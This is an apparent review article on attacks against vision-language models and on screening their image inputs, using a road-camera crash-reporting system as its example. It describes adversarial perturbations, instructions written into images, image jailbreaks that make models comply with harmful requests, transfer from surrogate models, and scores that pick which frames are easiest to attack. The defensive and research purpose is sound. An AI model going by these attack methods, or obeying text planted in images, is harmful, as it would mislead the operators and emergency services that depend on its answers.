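# Screening image inputs to deployed vision-language models: vulnerability scores, attack detectors and selective scrutiny

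## How images are used to attack vision-language models, and where screening fits

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input. Most VLMs respond in text, for example to caption photographs, read scanned documents, answer questions about screenshots or describe camera footage. Anyone who can get a VLM to process an image can try to manipulate the model, sometimes by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Operators can respond by screening, which means running a quick, inexpensive test on each incoming image and examining the flagged ones more closely. They can't examine every image closely because that takes time and money, and most images are presumably harmless.

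### From a road camera to an ambulance

A city that wants to learn about crashes from its road cameras probably has more footage than its staff can watch. In NYU Tandon's *New AI Model Helps Cities Analyse Traffic Risks at Scale*, New York University professor Kaan Ozbay calls manual video analysis "extremely time-consuming and expensive". *From Detection to Action* (2024) describes a system that monitors footage automatically. An object detector picks out collisions and fires in frames from CCTV cameras or drones. A small VLM called Moondream2 describes the scene, and the language model GPT-4 Turbo turns that description into a short incident report with suggested actions. The system then sends the report to the authorities, who can dispatch an ambulance. Its developers tested it on accident videos and in a simulator, and left live roads for future work.

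*DispatchRAG* (2026) argues that earlier systems of this sort are unsuitable for real dispatching because they give advice as free text, with no grounding in an emergency protocol or legal standard. That objection seems fair. The ambulance example is an illustration, but every component it depends on exists.

*Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) describes the common VLM design, which pairs a vision encoder with a language model. A frame enters the VLM as a grid of pixels, each with three color values between 0 and 255. The vision encoder turns the grid into an embedding, which consists of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what the image contains. In many VLMs, a connecting layer then converts the vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the operator's question, such as "Has there been a collision?" The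 language model generates an answer, and ordinary software either raises an alert or does nothing, depending on the answer.

An operator can intervene at every step. Before deployment, the operator can train the encoder on attacked images so that it resists them (adversarial training). Once the system is running, the operator can examine a frame's pixels, the embedding that the encoder produces, or the internal state of the language model as it generates its answer. After the model answers, the operator can hold the alert before an ambulance is sent and ask a person or another model to review it. Examining pixels is harder here than in a laboratory. According to *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (2026), CCTV footage is low-resolution, heavily compressed and often filmed at night, so a harmless frame may already look noisy.

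### The main kinds of attack

Most published attacks use an adversarial perturbation, a small and deliberately chosen change to the pixels. If x is the clean image and δ the perturbation, the model receives x + δ, and the attacker keeps every entry of δ within a limit ε. A limit of 16/255 means no color value changes by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

A per-image perturbation is made for one particular picture. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. Such attacks work on recent commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The test used 1,000 pairs of images per model, each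 with a picture to alter and a picture whose content the attacker wanted the model to describe.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that works when added to many different images, so the attacker only has to compute it once. Someone who had broken into a camera feed could add it to every frame, or only to the frames that mattered.

An attacker can write text into an image. The model reads the text and may act on it. On a highway, for example, the text could be on a banner beside the road. This attack needs no perturbation, so a screen that checks for suspicious pixel noise will not detect it.

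An image jailbreak differs from these attacks in its goal, which is to make the model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attacker may use either a perturbation or written text. Jailbreaks matter more to the operator of a public chatbot than to a highway agency, because the agency's own software supplies all the questions.

### Surrogates and transfer

To compute a good perturbation, an attacker normally needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and weights. The attacker can then calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the image step by step. Companies keep the weights of most commercial models secret, so attackers usually have only black-box access to them. They can query the deployed model repeatedly, which is slow and conspicuous, or build the attack on a surrogate model, to which they have white-box access, and hope that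 it also works on the target. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was built on.

Transfer might work on VLMs because many of them take their vision encoder from CLIP, and dozens of CLIP encoders are free to download. CLIP models are trained on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 CLIP encoders as surrogates to build a single universal perturbation with ε = 12/255. They searched for the δ that makes the embedding of x + δ as dissimilar as possible from the embedding of x, averaged over many images and encoders. To save compute, they used only a few encoders per step, favoring those that the current perturbation was failing to mislead.

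They then tested the perturbation on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool. On image classification, the success rate averaged 75.6% over eight datasets, compared with 48.4% for a perturbation built on one surrogate. Success rates against four complete VLMs (OpenFlamingo-3B, LLaVA-7B, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2) were lower and varied much more, from 4.0% to 67.3%, with both extremes on the same dataset. All four models are now old and small, so these figures are not a reliable estimate of success rates against current models.

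Huang and colleagues define success as the relative fall in the model's score on a task, so 75.6% is not the share of images on which the attack worked. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 20%, it has lost three quarters of its score, and the attack's success rate is 75%.

### Two questions for a screen

Image screening can use a vulnerability score, which estimates how easily an image could be attacked, or an attack detector, which estimates whether the received image has been tampered with. A detector should not flag a clean image, even one that would be easy to attack. An operator can compute vulnerability scores on clean archive footage to decide where extra protection would be worthwhile. Attackers can use the same kind of estimate. *Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* uses it to select which road-accident images to perturb on a limited budget.

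Five measures come up constantly in evaluations of attacks and screens.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its stated goal | The model misses the crash in 50 of 200 attacked frames: 25% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of attacked inputs that the screen flags | The screen flags 180 of 200 attacked frames: 90% |
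| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless inputs that the screen flags | The screen flags 100 of 10,000 harmless frames: 1% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random attacked input gets a higher score than a random harmless one | The attacked frame scores higher in 95 of 100 random pairs: about 0.95 |
| Base rate | Share of incoming inputs that are attacked | 10 of 100,000 incoming frames are attacked: 0.01% |

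A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than chance. AUROC measures how well a detector separates attack images from harmless ones across all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one threshold and accept its TPR and FPR. The base rate of attacks depends on the traffic, and when it is very low, most flagged images can be harmless even if the FPR looks small.

### What counts as a successful attack

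A great deal depends on the words "its stated goal" in the definition of ASR, and Liu and Lao (2026) measured how much in *VisInject*. They chose seven phrases that an attacker might want a model to say, such as "visit www.example.com", and built universal images for each phrase against three sets of open VLMs. They used an existing tool, AnyAttack, to convert these images into faint noise (ε = 16/255), which they added to seven ordinary pictures. They then asked the models in the matching set 15 harmless questions about each altered picture and compared the answers with those for the clean picture. The sets contained two, three and four models, or nine counting each set separately, so the design gives 7 phrases × 7 pictures × 9 models × 15 questions = 6,615 pairs of responses.

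The attack disturbed the answer in 66.4% of the pairs, according to a simple text-similarity test. A language model used as a judge found a substantial change in 46.6%. But only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two (0.030%) contained the phrase more or less word for word. The same results could therefore be presented as evidence of a strong attack or of a robust model, depending on which figure is reported.

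Neither extreme is good evidence about VLMs in general. The 66.4% averages two opposite results. BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, never registered a change, while the other three models changed their answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases. The attacked models had also served as the surrogates, so we can infer little from the figures about transfer to other models. Liu and Lao did try their best example on GPT-4o, which detected distortion in the image and did not repeat the attacker's address, but they tried only once and kept no transcript. They suspect that injected content was so rare because the AnyAttack step blurs specific words. For example, a target phrase about a "card number" tended to become "account number" in the output.

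They also write that the injections cluster on screenshots and documents. That would make some kinds of image easier to exploit than others, which a vulnerability score needs. The word-for-word hits did fall on a screenshot. Across all 50 hits, however, their percentages work out to 29 on four screenshots and documents and 21 on three photographs, or about seven per image in each group.

The rate that matters to the highway operator depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to hide a crash may only need to disrupt the model's answer, but one who wants to send an ambulance to an empty road needs the model to make a particular false statement. Judging by the *VisInject* figures, a universal perturbation is a poor way to produce such a statement.

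Per-image attacks work better against commercial models, although here too the success rate depends on how success is defined. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.20% on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a test with a strict threshold of 0.9 for the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's target. In that test, its attack succeeded between 3.3% and 15.0% of the time on commercial models. The two papers use different attacks, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

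### Do image jailbreaks transfer?

A jailbreak usually counts as successful if a judge model classifies the response as complying with the harmful request. *PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of such attacks, defines attack success rate (ASR) this way. The evidence on transfer has changed in the last two years.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2025) studied more than 40 open VLMs. The optimized images always jailbroke the model they were built on but almost never any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Optimizing one image against eight models at once did not make it transfer better. Images transferred only between nearly identical models. For instance, when the target differed from the attacked model only in having some extra training data, the target's harmfulness score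 rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

A year later, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) reported UltraBreak, an attack that does transfer. They built one image using a single surrogate model and tested it on others.

| Test set | Target models | ASR with no attack | ASR with UltraBreak |
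|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Five open models | 40.57% | 71.05% |
| AdvBench | Five open models | 5.96% | 52.19% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Five open models | 35.10% | 58.50% |
| Mixed subset | Three commercial models | 20.00% | 32.26% |

On SafeBench, the models complied with two fifths of the harmful requests without any attack, so the attack raised compliance by about 30 points, to 71%. On the commercial models, all of them small versions, it added 12 points. Some of the gain comes from the wording that accompanies the image. In a separate comparison on AdvBench, Cui and colleagues found an average success rate of 25.48% with the wording alone and 57.64% with the image added. For one model, LLaVA-1.6, the image made little difference (91.15% without it, 92.88% with it).

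Even so, the image clearly contributes on most of the other models, which suggests that image jailbreaks can transfer. This is compatible with what Schaeffer and colleagues reported. They wrote that they had tried seriously and largely failed to achieve transfer, but that a better optimization method might change the result. The newer experiments fit this account, since two older image jailbreaks that Cui and colleagues ran for comparison averaged 41.46% and 20.00% on SafeBench, no real improvement over no attack. Another recent attack, in *Seeing No Evil* (2026), used a larger noise limit of 32/255 and reached average rates of 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now well behind the frontier.

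Plain text in an image can be nearly as effective as an optimized image. FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the image as typed words, averaged 66.54% on SafeBench across the same five open models, less than five points behind UltraBreak. However, it needs a new image for every request.

Whether attacks transfer between models matters less to an operator who runs an unmodified open-weight VLM, since the attacker can download the same weights and optimize an image against them directly. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every model they attacked this way, typically within 500 optimization steps, whether or not its language model had been safety-trained. They concluded that a robust defense should include a way to detect when an input image is jailbreaking the model.

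## Scoring how easy an image is to attack

Vulnerability scores come from research on image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. It's easy to tell whether an attack on a classifier has worked, because you only have to check whether the label changed. The same attack, run at the same strength on a thousand images, will change some labels but not others. A vulnerability score is meant to predict which images' labels will change before anyone attacks them.

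### Distance to the decision boundary

An image is vulnerable if a very small perturbation is enough to change the model's output. For a classifier F and an image x, the size that matters is

δ̂(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖∞ for which F(x + δ) ≠ F(x),

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single color value. A vulnerability score should be high where δ̂ is low.

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images at which it switches from one label to another. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is the shortest step across the nearest boundary, so images close to a boundary are vulnerable. An image's distance from the boundary depends on the margin, which is how far the top label's score is ahead of the runner-up's, and the gradient, which measures how quickly that lead shrinks as the pixels change.

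Suppose the lead is 2 points and color values run from 0 to 1. If pushing every pixel in its worst direction reduces the lead by 100 points per unit of color, a perturbation of 2/100 = 0.02 erases it. That is about 5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If the same push reduces the lead by 400 points per unit, 0.005 is enough, or just over one step. The calculation is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a deep network, whose gradient changes as the pixels change. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives a similar relation for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For small perturbations, the amount an attacker can increase the loss is proportional to the size of the loss gradient.

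The example also shows that a model's confidence is an incomplete guide to vulnerability. Both images have the same lead, but one is four times easier to attack. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the gap between the top two labels on images that had resisted an attack and on ordinary images, and many of the ordinary images had the larger gap.

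### Predicting vulnerability for an unseen model

Measuring δ̂ directly requires attacking an image repeatedly at different strengths, and most attacks that do this well need the target model's weights. Earlier researchers measured δ̂ for one model at a time, mainly to choose training images. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) instead treats vulnerability as a property of the image that might hold across models, and trains a small network to predict it.

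They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 labels. They started with 10,000 images and three "seen" classifiers (VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet). For each image and classifier, they looked for the smallest perturbation that let the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) succeed. FGSM takes a single step, moving every color value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. They called an image vulnerable if a perturbation below 0.05 succeeded and robust if the attack needed more than 0.39.

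These are high estimates of δ̂, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. If color values run from 0 to 1, 0.39 is about 100 steps out of 255, which is easily visible. If an image survives an FGSM change that large, it may be because the attack is weak.

Next, Raina and Gales trained one predictor per classifier. Each predictor is a network with a single hidden layer that takes the classifier's internal encoding of the clean image and outputs the probability that the image is vulnerable. A second set of predictors outputs the probability that the image is robust. To score a new image, they averaged the three probabilities. They then tested the scores on 10,000 new images and a fourth classifier, a wide ResNet, that they had not used to train the predictors.

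Their two baselines treat low confidence as a sign of vulnerability. One uses the fourth classifier's confidence, and the other averages the confidence of the three seen classifiers. They also ran a cross-attack test, which evaluates the predictor on an attack that played no part in building it. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that starts from a random point and takes many small steps. Because PGD needs smaller perturbations, they lowered the two thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10.

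The table gives F1 scores for finding images that are vulnerable on all four classifiers, and for finding images that are robust on all four. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the group) and recall (the share of the group that the screen flags) into one number between 0 and 1.

| Images to find | Attack | Dataset | Target's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Trained predictor |
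|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Vulnerable | FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Vulnerable | PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| Vulnerable | PGD | CIFAR-100 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Robust | FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust | FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Robust | PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
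| Robust | PGD | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

The predictor has the highest score in every row, but on vulnerable images it beats the better baseline by only 0.004 to 0.023. The high scores in those rows are also less impressive than they look, because a screen that flags every image has an F1 of 0.82 if 70% of images are vulnerable. The predictor is far better than confidence at finding robust images, although some of its scores on them are very low.

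An operator only needs to know whether an image is vulnerable on the one model in use, and for this, confidence sometimes does better than the predictor. On CIFAR-10 with FGSM, the target's own confidence scored 0.693 for vulnerable images and the predictor scored 0.683. For robust images, the averaged confidence scored 0.502 and the predictor 0.435. On CIFAR-100, the predictor did better on both. No method could find images that were vulnerable on the target but on none of the seen models, and all F1 scores were below 0.02. This isn't surprising, because the predictor has no information about the target's individual weaknesses.

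### Do different attacks agree on which images are easy?

A score built with one attack is useful against another only if the same images are easy for both. To check this, Raina and Gales ranked images by smallest perturbation under FGSM and under five other attacks. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the correlations ran from about 0.82 to 0.95.

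That is strong agreement, and it supports their view that a new attack mostly requires a new threshold. An operator who had ranked an archive with FGSM could expect roughly the same images to be easy to attack with PGD. But all six attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, using the weights of the classifier under attack, so the correlations don't cover universal perturbations, transfer from a surrogate or instructions written into the picture. The correlations also compare measured perturbation sizes rather than predicted ones, so they are a rough upper limit on what a predictor trained on FGSM could achieve. PGD is the only unseen attack for which Raina and Gales report the predictor's performance.

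The same researchers, Raina and Gales (2023), got a much worse result with text in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*. They repeated the exercise on film reviews and tweets, with three seen language models and a fourth unseen one. The predictor still worked on the unseen model but failed on unseen attack methods, because the texts that were easy to attack with one method overlapped little with those that were easy to attack with another. Raina and Gales attribute this to differences in how the attacks define a small change. One attack may restrict which words it can replace, while another limits how far the meaning of a sentence can move.

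Image attacks give more consistent results about which images are easy to attack, probably because they share a measure of size. A VLM operator faces attacks with no obvious common measure, such as a perturbation of 8/255 and a banner containing an instruction. An image that is easy to attack with one may be hard to attack with the other.

### Scoring with gradients

Raina and Gales had to attack thousands of images on three classifiers before they could score any. Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) estimate vulnerability from the gradient instead, which takes less computation. In *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, treat the very small entries as zero, and call the share of zeros the zero gradient percentage. Inputs with a low percentage tend to be more vulnerable.

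The earlier arithmetic suggests that this is because thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one when nearly all the pixels have some effect. A pixel with a zero gradient contributes nothing to an attack, however much the attacker changes it. The percentage doesn't measure how large each effect is, so it can only approximate the distance to the boundary.

Across their datasets, Karunanayake and colleagues found that the inputs with the lowest percentages were on average 34.5% more susceptible than random ones, though it is unclear from their wording whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The measure also transferred between model architectures, so an attacker can compute it on a surrogate model. They built an attack that uses the score this way to select inputs first, and it outperformed two conventional black-box attack pipelines by 44.9% and 30.4%.

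### Ranking finished attacks

An attacker with several surrogates can test each attacked image on them instead of relying on theory. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, consider an attacker who gets only one attempt, such as someone trying to fool face recognition at an airport. They define the expected transferability of an attacked image as the probability that it fools a model drawn at random from all the possible target models.

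The simplest estimate is the share of surrogates that the image fools. With three surrogates, however, this share can take only four values, and hundreds of images may tie for first place. Levy and colleagues therefore use the probability p that each surrogate still gives to the true label y of the attacked image x′:

S(x′) = average over surrogates of (1 − p(y | x′)).

If three surrogates give the true label probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.8.

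They built attacks on one surrogate, ranked them with three others and tested them on a target model. The target's architecture differed from those of all four surrogates, except for some vision-transformer targets. Before building the attacks, they removed every image that a model misclassified without an attack. They used PGD to test 25 surrogate-target pairs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Depending on the pair, unranked attacks succeeded 19.6% to 60.2% of the time, and the top-ranked tenth succeeded 87.1% to 99.6% of the time. The gain within each pair was 39 to 71 percentage points.

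The results on road signs were weaker. For many of the pairs, few attacks transferred, and the ranking missed some that did. In the worst pair, 1.4% of all attacks succeeded, compared with 15.0% in the top 5% of the ranking. A perfect ranking would have reached 30.0% there.

Levy and colleagues also tried ranking images by one surrogate's confidence on the clean version. This helped in only 45 of 100 combinations of dataset, surrogate and target, and only for the single top-ranked image. Raina and Gales found confidence more useful, but they averaged it over three models or used the target's own, and they weren't predicting whether attacks would transfer between models.

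A single surrogate is an unreliable basis for a score. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and training method but different random weights. For a given attack and target, the two surrogates gave the same transfer result in only about 80% of cases, and some of those matches would occur by chance. Levy and colleagues saw a related effect with two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on the same images. Attacks built on one succeeded on that model 98% of the time and on the other about 20%.

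### Reading vulnerability from texture

All the scores so far require a trained model for the task. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, argue that the picture alone contains enough information. They noticed that attacks succeed more often on images in which the main object is small, and on images with weak texture and low contrast. Their measure, Object Texture Intensity (OTI), combines the two:

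OTI(x) = ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁ / (C × H × W).

Here f ∗ x is the image after a Sobel filter, which responds strongly at edges and gives zero on flat areas. The mask object(x) is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the filtered image by the mask pixel by pixel, which erases the background. The formula then sums the absolute values and divides by the number of color channels times the image's height and width.

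For a gray image of 4 × 4 pixels, the divisor is 16. If the object covers four pixels with filter values of 200, 120, 0 and 80, the sum is 400 and the OTI is 25. If the object in a second image of the same size covers only two pixels, each with a value of 40, the sum is 80 and the OTI is 5. The method ranks the second image as more vulnerable because its OTI is lower.

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that shrinking or blurring an object removes information the classifier relies on, which moves the image closer to a decision boundary. The second is that adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail, so an object with strong fine detail may be harder to obscure. Both are plausible, but the experiments measure attack success and don't test either mechanism directly.

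In the main experiment, they ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by vulnerability and built attacks on one surrogate. They then compared the attack success rate (ASR) for the most vulnerable 10% with that for randomly chosen images.

| Setting | ASR gain in the most vulnerable 10% |
|---|---|
| Untargeted attack (any wrong label) | 13.39% |
| Untargeted attack built on several surrogates | 13.55% |
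| Untargeted attack on adversarially trained models | 12.24% |
| Targeted attack (a label the attacker chose) | 6.79% |

These are very probably percentage points, because Liang and colleagues define the gain as one success rate minus another, although they write "%". If random images gave an ASR of 60%, a gain of 13.39 points would raise it to about 73%, while a relative gain of 13.39% would raise it only to about 68%.

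A bigger problem with the untargeted figures is that some of the 13 points may be ordinary error that would have occurred without an attack. Liang and colleagues' formula counts an attack as successful whenever the target model mislabels the attacked image, and they describe no step that removes images the model already mislabels. They also say that small objects and weak textures are difficult to classify. The targeted gain of 6.79 points is less exposed to this problem, since a model will rarely choose the attacker's label by accident. That gain is modest, but it suggests that OTI captures a real difference in how easy images are to attack.

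Pestana and colleagues had studied texture six years earlier and found what looks like the opposite pattern. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three classifiers all labeled correctly. They attacked each one with PGD at ε = 0.01, and only 15,554 (3.6%) kept the right label on all three. These became the robust group, and an equal number of the others the non-robust group.

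They calculated 72 texture statistics (six properties in four directions at three pixel distances) from a grayscale version of each photograph. Using only these numbers, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, told the two groups apart with 75.0% accuracy, where chance is 50% because the groups are the same size. Neural networks given the full photographs reached about 88%. Robust photographs are rare in the original pool, so only about one in ten of those the random forest classified as robust there would actually be robust.

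The most informative statistic was dissimilarity, the average difference in brightness between pixels a short distance apart, which is close to what a Sobel filter measures. Photographs with high dissimilarity were more likely to be non-robust, but Liang and colleagues treat strong texture as protective.

Background clutter could explain part of the conflict, since Pestana and colleagues measured the whole picture and OTI covers only the object. It can't explain all of it, because Liang and colleagues also tested texture over the whole image, and weak texture still predicted attack success better than chance. Pestana and colleagues also attacked their classifiers directly, whereas the main OTI experiments used transfer attacks. Nearly 400 of the 1,000 labels had no robust photographs, so the random forest may have partly learned which subjects are robust. Its 72 statistics also overlap so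 heavily that the direction of one statistic's apparent effect can depend on the others. Together, the two studies don't establish that strong texture makes an image safer.

### What each score needs

| Score | To score one image | Beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor (Raina and Gales) | The image and the seen models | Attacks on thousands of images |
| Zero gradient percentage (Karunanayake and colleagues) | The image, a label and a model's gradients | A trained target or surrogate |
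| Transferability ranking (Levy and colleagues) | A finished attack, the true label and several surrogates | A surrogate on which to build the attack |
| Object Texture Intensity (Liang and colleagues) | The image and an object mask | A tool for finding objects, or masks drawn by hand |
| Texture statistics (Pestana and colleagues) | The image | Robust and non-robust examples, found by attacking three models |

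The label is the hardest of these to get in live use, because an operator who knew the correct answer for each frame wouldn't need the model. To compute gradients, the operator can use the model's own answer instead of the label, but that answer may already be wrong if the frame has been attacked. Transferability ranking suits an archive in which staff have already marked the crashes, because they can attack those frames themselves and see which attacks transfer best.

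Another weakness of scores computed on incoming images is that an attack may change the score as well as the model's answer. When Pestana and colleagues tested their screens on images with PGD noise, the random forest's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.1%, and one neural network's fell from 88.0% to 67.3%. Simple statistics were less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

OTI avoids the label problem, and Liang and colleagues call it "model-free", although on ImageNet they used a neural network to find the object. This works well enough on photographs with one obvious subject. In a highway frame, the object might be the damaged car, both vehicles or the whole blocked lane, and a tool that picks out the most eye-catching thing could choose a billboard. A distant crash filmed at night would get a low OTI under almost any mask, as would much of the harmless footage around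 it. Only tests on VLMs can show whether ranking such frames by OTI predicts which ones an attacker could exploit.

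## Whether vulnerability scores work for vision-language models

Two 2026 studies tested whether simple measurements of a clean image can predict how easily an attacker could use it to mislead a VLM. One found that they work very well on road footage, while the other found that they barely work on everyday photographs. The studies used different attacks, models, images and definitions of vulnerability, so both could be right.

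### Choosing which road frames to attack

*Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* considers an attacker who can alter only a small share of a road camera's frames. The attacker has a targeted universal perturbation, meant to make the model give one chosen answer whatever the frame shows.

X-Transfer, the method of Huang and colleagues, can build targeted perturbations as well as untargeted ones. The targeted version moves each image's embedding toward the embedding of a text t, such as "an empty road", by finding the δ that maximizes

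average over images of sim(image encoder(x + δ), text encoder(t)),

where sim measures how similar two vectors are.

To decide which frames to alter, the attacker first tries the perturbation on surrogate models and records where it succeeds. The attacker then trains a predictor to link those outcomes to features of the clean images. The trained predictor can score new frames without querying any model.

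The triaging study tested vulnerability scores on a road accident monitoring task with six VLMs and two universal attacks, X-Transfer and AnyAttack. When the attacker used the scores to pick 1% of the images to alter, the attack success rate reached 73–97%. The advantage over random selection was largest when the attacker altered only a small share of the images. Simple low-level image statistics accounted for most of the gain, and a predictor trained on one attack lost little accuracy on the other.

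"Up to" means that these are the best results, and the study's abstract gives no success rate for randomly chosen frames to compare them with. The figures from Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of what that rate might be. Their untargeted perturbation lowered task scores by an average of 19% on MiniGPT-4, 32% on LLaVA, 43% on OpenFlamingo and 59% on BLIP-2 across four datasets. These are relative falls in captioning and question-answering scores, and targeted attacks are usually harder. Even so, 73–97% would probably be a real improvement over random selection, and a very large one for a model like MiniGPT-4.

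The cross-attack result is less general than it sounds, because AnyAttack depends on CLIP just as X-Transfer does. Liu and Lao describe AnyAttack as passing an image through a CLIP encoder and then through a second network that turns the resulting vector into noise. This shared dependence on CLIP may explain why the same frames are easy for both attacks. An attack optimized directly on the VLM, or a banner with written text, might work best on other frames.

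It's also unclear what the simple statistics reflect. Brightness and contrast can indicate which camera took a frame, the time of day and the weather. A predictor might learn that one camera's night footage is easy to attack, which would help that camera's operator but might not apply in another city. The model may also miss crashes in dark frames without any attack. If the attacker's chosen answer is "no accident", these frames would count as successful attacks unless the researchers removed them first. The abstract doesn't mention removing them, and it doesn't describe a test in which a defender uses the scores to choose which frames to check.

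### A weak result on everyday photographs

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, attacked a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 200 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They had full access to the model and computed a separate perturbation for each photograph, with ε = 16/255. They tried to make the model describe every photograph as "A coconut.", a caption far from anything COCO covers.

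Each attack had two stages of 500 steps. The first stage worked on the vision encoder alone and tried to pull its output toward the target. The second stage continued on the whole model. Arokiaraj and colleagues then sorted the images into three groups:

| Group | Loss after the first stage | "Coconut" in the model's description | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Below 0.5 | Yes | 38 |
| Gap | Below 0.5 | No | 9 |
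| Resistant | 0.5 or more | Not part of the definition | 153 |

They measured vulnerability by the first-stage loss, where a low loss means that the encoder was easy to mislead. They also checked which properties of the clean image correlated with this loss.

| Property of the clean image | Correlation with loss (r) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Object Texture Intensity (OTI) | −0.050 | 0.484 |
| Texture over the whole image | −0.275 | 0.0001 |
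| High-frequency (very fine) detail | −0.299 | below 0.001 |
| Structural regularity | −0.033 | 0.641 |

OTI, the score that multiplies an edge filter by an object mask, had almost no correlation with loss. Two other measures in the table have correlations more than five times as strong, although the abstract of *Corrupted but Correct* calls OTI the "best predictor". Even those correlations are weak, since a correlation of −0.299 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in loss. A regression on nine image features explained about 7% of the variation in loss on images not used to fit it (a cross-validated R² of 0.069).

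The two stronger correlations also have the opposite sign from what Liang and colleagues would predict. On Qwen, images with more texture had a lower loss, so they were easier to mislead. This agrees with what Pestana and colleagues found on classifiers.

The way OTI is calculated also matters. Arokiaraj and colleagues first tried a simplified version that averaged the texture inside a box around the object, and got −0.218. The published formula, which also gives larger objects a higher score, moved the result closer to zero, at −0.050, possibly because dense texture made images easier to attack while large objects made them harder, so the two effects canceled out. Object size may be the more reliable part of the measure. When Liang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on classifiers, object area generally predicted attack success better than whole-image texture did.

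The difference in attacks explains OTI's failure better than the type of network does. The OTI experiments mostly used transfer attacks, and OTI was only about half as useful for targeted ones. Arokiaraj and colleagues blame the type of network, writing that researchers had developed and tested such measures only on convolutional classifiers, which depend more on texture than Qwen's vision transformer does. But Liang and colleagues used a vision transformer as one of their two main surrogates and included several transformers among their targets, and OTI still worked.

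Arokiaraj and colleagues also trained classifiers on the image features. Accuracy was 69.0% with the simpler features and fell to 64.0% when they added 72 texture statistics and switched to a random forest. They don't specify what the classifiers had to predict. If it was the three groups, both classifiers did worse than always guessing "resistant", which is right for 153 of 200 images (76.5%). If it was two groups of equal size, 69% would be modestly better than chance.

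They suggest that a picture's subject matters more than its pixels, because 50–67% of the images of trucks and trains were susceptible and none of the images of birds or beds were. The 200 images are spread over COCO's 80 kinds of object, so each percentage may come from only a few photographs.

### Does the language model decide?

Arokiaraj and colleagues argue that pixels predict so little because the attack corrupts the vision encoder's output about equally for every image. In their account, the language model then either follows the corrupted signal or suppresses it. If they were right, an operator would learn little from scoring the image, but their evidence has serious problems.

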